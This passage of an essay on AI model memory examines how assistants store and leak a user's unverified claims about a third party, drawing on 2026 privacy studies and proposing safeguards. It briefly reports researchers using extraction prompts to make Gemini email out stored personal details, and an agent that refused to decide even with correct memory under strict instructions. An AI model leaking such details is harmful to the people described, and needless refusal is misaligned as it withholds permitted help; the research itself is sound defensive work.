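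A claim can also affect a message that never mentions it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants memories that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, and had them answer routine requests about hotels, travel and meals. A second model saw only the request and the reply and tried to guess the attribute. Asking for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, for example, suggests diabetes without naming it. The researchers subtracted the guesses that were also right when the memory contained nothing sensitive.

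When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. Given five sampled replies and three guesses, the second model could still guess it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. A filter that searches Anna's outgoing emails for "alcoholic" or "stole" would miss hints like these. Keeping the note out of the model's context is the surest protection, because the model's replies then can't hint at what it says.

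The risk grows when an assistant can send messages itself. Jarin and colleagues used prompts designed to draw out the account holder's stored details, and got Gemini to send emails containing details that the current conversation did not mention. The emails revealed 31.9% of the details the researchers tried to extract, and 71% of the attributes leaked at least once. The leaked details included the names of family members, who had no say in this.

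### Telling the model that it has one side of the story

If the note does reach the model, the software can add an instruction such as "This is the user's account. The other person may disagree." This requires almost no extra resources, and a company could introduce it faster than the other options.

Kwon's results suggest that labelling claims as unverified would work only partly. Marking the note about Alice as "unverified" reduced wrong decisions from 72% to an average of 38% with mem0. A strong instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions completely, but the agent then refused to decide even when the memory was correct. The agent worked properly only when it could check a second source, an official staff directory, and there is no such source for Anna's quarrel with Ben.

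Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, found a similar trade-off in what an assistant says about someone else. They invented 40 conversations between pairs of people who share a virtual room with an AI agent. Each person had eight personal attributes, four that came up in the conversation and four that appeared only in that person's profile. When one person asked about the other and the agent had both profiles, the model Qwen 3.6 revealed something from the profile in 45.3% of its answers.

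The researchers repeated the questions with that model and added instructions. On the 80 questions about something the other person had not said aloud, a privacy instruction reduced disclosure from 47.5% to 24.4%, and a stricter one that called the profiles confidential reduced it to 8.8%. The other 40 questions were about facts the person had already mentioned. The model answered 75.0% of these from the conversation without instructions, 61.5% with the privacy instruction (a difference that could be due to chance), and only 20.5% with the strict one.

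An assistant following the strict rule would be useless to Anna if it refused to discuss what she had just told it about Ben. The milder rule is better for her, but in the test, which covered one mid-sized model, it still allowed about half the disclosures it was meant to prevent. Other models may balance usefulness and privacy better.

Instructions also depend on the model understanding why the information is sensitive, and later training can damage that understanding. Goel, Emde and colleagues (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026) trained models on 3,000 harmless examples of a very proactive office assistant. The models' accuracy on a test of when to share information fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models. Training two smaller OpenAI models on empathetic conversations reduced their accuracy by 24.3% and 20.4%, but hardly changed their results on a standard safety test. A company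 that tunes a model to give warmer relationship advice could therefore make it less discreet about Ben without noticing.

### Anna writes Ben a reference letter

In November, Ben wants to rent a new flat. Anna held the lease on their old one, so he asks her for a reference. She asks the assistant to write to his new landlord that he always paid his half of the rent on time.

With the old design, the software searches for "Ben", finds "Ben is an alcoholic who stole from the user" and gives it to the model. The model may mention the theft in the letter it writes. More likely, it praises only his punctuality or suggests that the landlord ask for a larger deposit. Anna may sign the letter without noticing this, and the landlord may suspect a problem with Ben.

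With the structured record, the software first identifies the task as a message to someone else about Ben. The record excludes that use, so the software withholds both the record and the passage in the March chat. The model receives Anna's request and the tenancy dates, and writes a short letter about the rent.

Anna may still have doubts about vouching for Ben. The assistant can ask whether there is anything she would rather not confirm, so she can raise the matter without the assistant bringing up an old accusation. If she says she still thinks he stole from her, the assistant can suggest a letter that covers only the rent and let her decide whether to help him.

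If Ben was violent, withholding everything would be a mistake, because Anna might send him a letter that includes her new address. The software could handle this in two separate steps. One model would write the letter without access to the warning, and another would read the warning and advise only Anna, for example to leave out her address. This would take more computing. It would also need careful engineering, because if an error passed the warning to the first model, the warning could again reach the landlord.

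In the letter, Anna also says that Ben always paid his rent. A fair memory system would store that next to her suspicion, because saving only her complaints would give a distorted picture of Ben even if every complaint was accurate.

The first step is the weakest because a request like "Help me with this letter" doesn't show who the letter is for, and a task can change halfway through a conversation. When the software is in doubt, it could leave the record out of any text meant for someone else. It would sometimes omit something Anna wanted to include, but she can type it in herself.

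### Deleting everything about one person

If Ben's objection succeeds, or Anna wants to forget about him, deleting the note is easy, but copies of the claim may remain elsewhere, including in the search index. The index usually stores an embedding of each note, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning, so that a search for "money trouble" can find a note about theft.

*Memorilla* (2026), which describes a memory system built on embeddings, notes that these stored numbers can still encode sensitive information. They are kept outside the language model, so the system can delete them without retraining the model. A summary is harder to handle because one sentence may mix facts about Ben with facts about Anna, and the software would have to rewrite it from the remaining sources.

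The record has a "Copies" field so that the software can look in the right places. Without it, the software would need to search Anna's account for every reference to Ben, including "my ex" and "him". A model could do most of this within one account, but it might confuse Ben with an earlier boyfriend. Anna should be able to check the list before the software deletes anything, because the listed material may include her only record of abuse.

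Deletion in current products looks unreliable. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories from their test accounts, waited 48 hours and questioned the assistants again. In accounts trained with ordinary chats, ChatGPT still correctly answered 26.7% of direct questions about individual attributes, Copilot 23.8%, Replika 13.4%, Claude 0.6% and Gemini none, though other kinds of prompts got a few details out of Gemini. The researchers had used unusual details to make lucky guesses less likely. Some of this may be delay, because OpenAI and Anthropic normally take up to 30 days to remove deleted chats. But a user who had just deleted a claim about Ben would reasonably expect the assistant to stop using it at once.

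Users also can't choose to delete what they can't see. On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory pages did. In the accounts trained with ordinary chats, Gemini and Copilot displayed no stored attributes.

### A list of people not to remember

Deleting the old claims doesn't stop Anna from mentioning Ben again next week. To keep new claims about him out of memory, the software needs a list of people it must not remember, and it has to store Ben's name there to recognise him. Direct marketers likewise have to keep the names of people who ask for no more letters.

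The list is fairly harmless if it covers only Anna's account. It might contain "Ben, the user's former partner", which her chats reveal anyway. A list for all accounts would need to distinguish him from the many other Bens who have not complained, so the provider would need his full name and perhaps his phone number or the names of people close to him. The provider would then hold a register of people who fear that others are talking about them, which could be more revealing than many of the notes the list prevents.

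The provider could store codes in place of names, as WhatsApp did with phone numbers. But names are easy to guess, so anyone who obtained the list and the coding method could encode likely names and look for matches. Codes also fail when Anna misspells Ben's surname or leaves it out.

The assistant's behaviour can also reveal who is on the list. If Anna notices that her assistant remembers everyone except Ben, she can infer that he has complained. A stranger could use the same test to check whether a particular person is on the list. And if Ben was violent, he could add himself to the list and make Anna's assistant forget every warning about him. The provider should therefore limit a list entry to claims that do not concern anyone's safety, but then it again faces the problem of recognising such claims.

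### Storage the provider cannot read

Anna's devices could encrypt the memory with a key that the provider doesn't have, as long as the model also runs where the provider can't look. A hacker who broke into the provider's storage would then get only scrambled text. Wang and colleagues' two-part store lacks this protection because the same system manages both parts.

Encryption changes who can read the note but not how it affects the answers Anna gets. It also prevents the provider from searching for Ben's name, correcting the record or checking that a deletion has worked. Filters, expiry dates and limits on use can still work because the software on Anna's device can apply them without the provider's involvement. If they are on by default, Ben gets some protection even though he has no one to contact about the note.

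Anna also takes on new risks. If she loses the key, she may lose her record of what happened, and anyone who can unlock her phone can read everything. The search index needs the same encryption as the notes because its embeddings could reveal what the notes contain.

### What products offer today

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already offer simple versions of some of these options. All three have a chat mode that creates no memories. Claude also limits sensitive matters by default, Gemini automatically deletes old chats, and ChatGPT has a "Don't mention this again" option.

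Anna controls nearly all of these settings, and most of them apply to whole chats or subjects. None of the three companies appears to offer a way to delete everything about one person across chats, summaries and files, a field that marks a claim as one side's account, or a list that Ben could join. These features don't require unusual technology, since Zhan and colleagues got their labels to work with ordinary commercial models.

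### Whose secrets do the tests protect?

A limited search of the research literature found no test of what assistants do with a user's claims about a non-user. Most tests of memory and privacy ask whether an assistant gives away its own user's secrets. Jarin and colleagues even restricted the text they pasted in to the account holder's own information, although this included the names of relatives. The closest tests each cover part of Ben's situation:

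| Test | Whom the information is about | Where it comes from | Might it be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | The user | The user's stored profile | No |
| Yang and colleagues | The user | The user's earlier sessions | No |
| Huang and colleagues | The user | Stored records about the user | No |
| Jarin and colleagues | The user | The user's chats | No |
| Al-Ratrout and colleagues | Another person in the room | That person's own profile | No |
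| Kwon | An employee | A user's remark | Yes |

Contextual integrity helps describe the missing case, in which the user supplies information about someone else. In most of these tests, the user is also the subject of the information, so researchers can ask what that one person would want to share. But Anna supplies the claim about Ben, and the two may want opposite things. Labels based on her wishes would require the model to reveal whatever helps her, while labels based on his might require it to forget that he was violent.

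Researchers could adapt the existing methods by giving an assistant a mix of true and false accusations, then setting it tasks such as the email about the deposit, the reference letter and a question about whether to meet the person alone. One score would count how often the assistant states an accusation as fact or passes it on to someone else. Another would count how often it uses a true warning to protect the user. Researchers would need both scores because an assistant that forgot everything about Ben would get a perfect score on fairness but could fail to warn Anna before she met a violent man.
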